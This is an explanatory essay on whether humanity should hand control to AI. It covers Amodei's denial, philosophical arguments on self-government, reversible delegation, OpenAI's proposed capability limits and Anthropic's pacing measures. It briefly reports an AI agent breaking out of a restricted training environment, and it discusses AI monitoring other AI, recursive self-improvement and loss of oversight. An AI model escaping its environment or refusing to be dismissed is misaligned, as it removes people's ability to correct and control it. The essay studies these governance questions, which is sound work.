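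Amodei answered on the day the report appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026) ("Amodei denies advocating handing free will to AI") adds that he thinks people may want to take part in some activities that AI does better, to keep their understanding of important matters and control over them. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

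The report and the denial are mostly compatible. Mills wrote about ceding "some decision-making power", while Amodei denied wanting AI to govern. Someone could want AI to drive every car and still reject rule by AI. Of the remarks in the table, only the one about the economy clearly describes AI governing, because the AI would decide who gets what. But Amodei described this as one possibility and said the distribution could derive from human values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls Axios's framing uncharitable and says that, as far as he knows, the denial matches Amodei's other public statements.

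Williams doesn't believe the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that Amodei supports handover, and he also cites much more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Those statements are good evidence of what the people who made them believe, but weaker evidence about Amodei, whose colleagues may disagree with him. Jan Leike, a senior researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed handoverism too, according to Mowshowitz. At most, Williams's evidence shows that the view has supporters near the top of the company, not what Amodei privately believes.

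Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talk about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called a gradual handover of control to AI a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, has also opposed it. All three run or help run companies that sell increasingly autonomous AI, and all have a commercial reason to sound protective of human control.

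### Why deciding might matter in itself

Amodei also argued that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026) ("Anthropic's CEO calls the claim that AI should take over human will absurd"). This is only partly right, because much of the usual case against autocrats is that they are greedy, cruel or badly informed, and a well-designed AI might be none of these. An argument against government by such an AI has to show what would be wrong with autocracy even under a good ruler.

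In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a perfect despot who was wise, kind and aware of everything that happened in the country. The result, he wrote, would be one man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". Mill thought people rarely think hard about a question when their conclusions will change nothing, so he expected people under such a ruler to lose their intelligence. He expected them to lose their concern for one another too, because they would have nothing to do for their country.

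This argument is about results, specifically the effect on people's characters, so a despot could not make up for the loss with better roads. The record of Go gives the argument qualified support, since professionals kept improving after AI surpassed them, in a game where their own moves still decided who won. However, the record also suggests that people can stay mentally sharp through competitions that have no effect on how anyone governs the country.

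The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives people a reason to keep control even if AI decides better. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is so kind that he never interferes. Pettit holds that the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and the slave could not stop him. Freedom, on this view, means that nobody has uncontrolled power over you. People ruled by a benevolent AI would therefore be unfree, however well it treated them, unless they could remove it.

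Richard Arneson, another philosopher, argues that nobody has a right to power over other people, even the small amount a vote gives, unless giving it to them produces better results. If voters choose a worse vaccination policy than an AI would have chosen, children who had no vote may die. His argument is the most serious objection to the self-government reason. It hardly affects a patient's right to refuse an operation, but it shows that "people should decide their own affairs" is too simple a defence of elections, because voters also decide each other's affairs. Pettit could reply that an AI nobody can remove has far more uncontrolled power than any voter.

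Dean Ball of OpenAI, in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), wants people to keep their autonomy in using AI even if this sometimes reduces security and economic growth. He adds that no amount of discovery or growth would justify losing individual autonomy in the long run. Like Drago and Laine, he fears that rulers who no longer need people's cooperation could let them keep the vote but leave them little power. His view commits him to something close to the premise that the power to decide is worth keeping whatever people lose by it. But he is writing about autonomy in the long run, so he could let AI drive cars without contradicting himself.

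*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) adapts a Harvard lecture in which Ball attacked his industry's fatalism. The views are his own, not OpenAI's. In the lecture, he said researchers largely agree that AI will exceed human abilities and so be better suited to running companies and governments. He argued that "a positive vision for our institutional future" is missing, The Harvard Crimson reports. His point is that people have thought much harder about building AI than about which institutions could keep them in charge of it. He proposes, among other things, that any high-stakes AI action affecting bystanders must be traceable to a responsible person or to an organisation that people control.

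Teslo objects to handing control to AI on grounds of consent. She asks what democracy would mean if AI settled the direction of civilisation, and when most of humanity would have agreed to this. The writer Scott Alexander seems to her to favour handover if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. She quotes him as saying he would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", but she doubts that anyone could establish that it was aligned.

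But suppose someone could be sure that an AI was fully aligned. It would care about what people care about, and many people care about governing themselves, so it might hand most decisions back. That would make Alexander's proposal far less frightening, though the AI would still decide which decisions to return and could change its mind. The consent objection would also remain, because the people who checked the AI would probably be a small group in California.

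### Delegation that people can take back

A family that lets a solicitor manage its money can dismiss her next month. A family that gives her the money can't. Both have delegated, and calling both "handing over control" hides the difference that matters most. To take back a power they have given to AI, people need four things:

1. They can tell that the AI is deciding badly, or in a way they no longer want.
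2. Someone has the authority and the practical means to end the arrangement.
3. The AI complies.
4. People can manage without it, because they have kept the necessary skills or have another system ready.

A delegation can lose these one at a time without any change in the law. In a country where nobody under 40 had learned to drive and new cars had no steering wheels, parliament could still ban AI drivers, but ambulances would stop running. Another company's software would let the country replace one AI, but the country would still rely on AI drivers.

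Being able to reverse a delegation is valuable even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose a country lets AI run its hospitals for 100 years. There is a 95% chance that this improves matters by 1 unit a year, and a 5% chance that the AI has a hidden fault and makes them worse by 30 units a year. If the decision is permanent, the expected result is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −55

If people notice the fault and end the arrangement after two years, it is

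0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 60 = +92

The AI is equally good in both cases. If there is only an even chance that anyone ever notices the fault, the expected result falls to about +18. Much of the value of a right to dismiss the AI therefore depends on whether people can see what it is doing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that they won't be able to. Castro quotes him as saying that people may understand nothing of finance, politics or science within five to 20 years.

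On Pettit's account, the right to dismiss the AI matters even if people never use it. A country that is happy with how an AI runs its hospitals is still governing itself if it could take back control. So self-government doesn't require a person in every decision, but people must keep the four conditions in place. A large capability gap threatens at least two of these conditions: noticing the problem and getting the AI to comply.

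### A limit on the gap

One way to protect those conditions is to stop the gap between AI and human abilities from growing too large. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also want companies to agree that each must show its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each new threshold.

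Their reason goes beyond the usual worry about misaligned AI. Even if AI is perfectly aligned, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is at least partly an argument for self-government, because someone who cared only about good outcomes would have little reason to restrain an AI that was certain to produce them.

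The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model gives every possible next word a probability. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the text has two words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

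Perplexity is easy to measure, and models don't quickly reach the top score on it, as they do on many tests. But it is an awkward way to compare models' abilities with people's. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, though these models were far from able to do most people's jobs. Further training can also make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity while its models became more capable in the ways that worry people.

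OpenAI also says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a better test of control because it directly concerns the first of the four conditions, but it is much harder to quantify.

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That describes its present effect but isn't quite fair to the idea, since companies could agree that there should be a limit before they agree on a number. OpenAI says it has already accepted some delay. In September, the company stopped work on its strongest models for a time when an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment.

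### A limit on the pace

A few hours earlier, Amodei (2026) had published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control of the overall pace of progress. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities must advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

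He rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

Anthropic has taken two steps on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). It will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

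The 14-day wait offers little protection at today's pace. If a company trains a new frontier model every 90 days, the wait slows its research by less than a sixth, and the previous model can continue the research in the meantime. The wait would be fairly strong protection if AI could build its own successor in a day, because each generation would then take 15 days instead of one, provided that only the newest model could build the next.

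Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's proposed slowdown hopelessly inadequate. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after Amodei's new essay he revised this to 85 km/h. Häggström optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, and a 14-day wait for each would add only 12 weeks.

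Limiting only the pace of AI development would eventually allow any capability gap. Slowing down helps if researchers use the extra time to find out where the danger begins, which is Amodei's hope for safety research. OpenAI's proposal would limit the gap itself and so give companies a stopping point, but someone would first have to set the number.

### Whether every plan ends in handover

Mowshowitz thinks nobody has a workable way to build superintelligence and keep people in control. Every alternative to handing control to AI that he has seen either leads to something worse or is too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. He thinks AI companies mostly know that a handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer, so they talk about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with help from wiser AIs, will find a solution.

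Competition is an obvious reason for the instability. Like the insurers that replace their claims staff one after another, companies could all end up run by AI without anyone choosing it. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. Roon observes that organisations, whatever their original goal, converge on bringing about the machine future faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, has made one of the more detailed proposals for avoiding this, which Mowshowitz summarises. People would use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and stop them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world, much as a police force stays better equipped than criminals. Barak accepts that the plan would fail at the present rate of AI progress. It needs a cap on that rate, and he doesn't know a good way to set or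 enforce one. The plan would also leave people dependent on the aligned systems, so it is more convincing as a way to control dangerous AI than as a way to preserve self-government.

A handover could also begin inside the AI companies, before the public has chosen anything. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research warns of this risk and wants companies to report to the government how much of the relevant work they have automated. Outsiders could learn from such reports that a handover was under way while they could still object, though the reports would not prevent it. The reports might include figures like Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, which Anthropic published voluntarily.

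The best reply to Mowshowitz is that people can keep control of a process without controlling each step. Narayanan, writing before Mowshowitz's post, argued that people need not be in the loop for every task as long as they can oversee the whole process at enough points and companies invest in human understanding and in control of AI. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every well-defined task, because somebody has to do the vaguer work in between. He thinks this bottleneck is good for safety. It could disappear if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people, so he wants governments to regulate that loop, which he thinks is easier to regulate than superintelligence in general.

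This answers Mowshowitz for AI that is ahead of people but still needs them for something. It is less convincing for vastly superhuman AI, which could presumably also do the work in between. The oversight points would then slow the process down without improving it, and every company would have a reason to remove them. But Narayanan proposes to regulate the step that he thinks could lead to such AI, and OpenAI's limits, taken literally, would forbid it until people could control it. Both proposals are therefore closer to Mowshowitz's exception than they look, since they would keep people in control by preventing some kinds of AI from being built, at least for now. Their disagreement with Mowshowitz is about whether governments and companies could maintain such a limit.

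### What the public wants

Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically set the bounds for AI, but that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. The new proposal still relies on society to decide, without explaining how it would do so.

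Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted to replace people with machines, and that nobody would if given the chance. He is criticizing Amodei, but the objection applies equally to the other companies trying to build such AI. Nobody did vote for it, although voters rarely choose technologies directly and legislatures could still restrict this one. How people would vote is an empirical question.

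Existing surveys give only indirect evidence. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026 in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, 14% were comfortable with one nearby, and 77% worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs. These questions measure attitudes to data centres and electricity costs, and someone might oppose a data centre because of the noise and still trust an AI judge. Castro also mentions a November survey by USC Annenberg that found broad support for greater oversight, but a person can want stricter rules for AI companies without having a view on whether AI should eventually make political decisions.

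Williams says handover is extremely unpopular with the public. That is plausible, but answers would probably depend on the wording. People would probably say no to "Should AI rule humanity?" and yes to "Should hospitals use the safest available system?", though either question could describe the same gradual change. Researchers would learn more by asking people whether an AI should set their town's next budget if it had made better budgets than the council for ten years. They would ask this twice, once supposing that the council could take the power back and once supposing that it could not.
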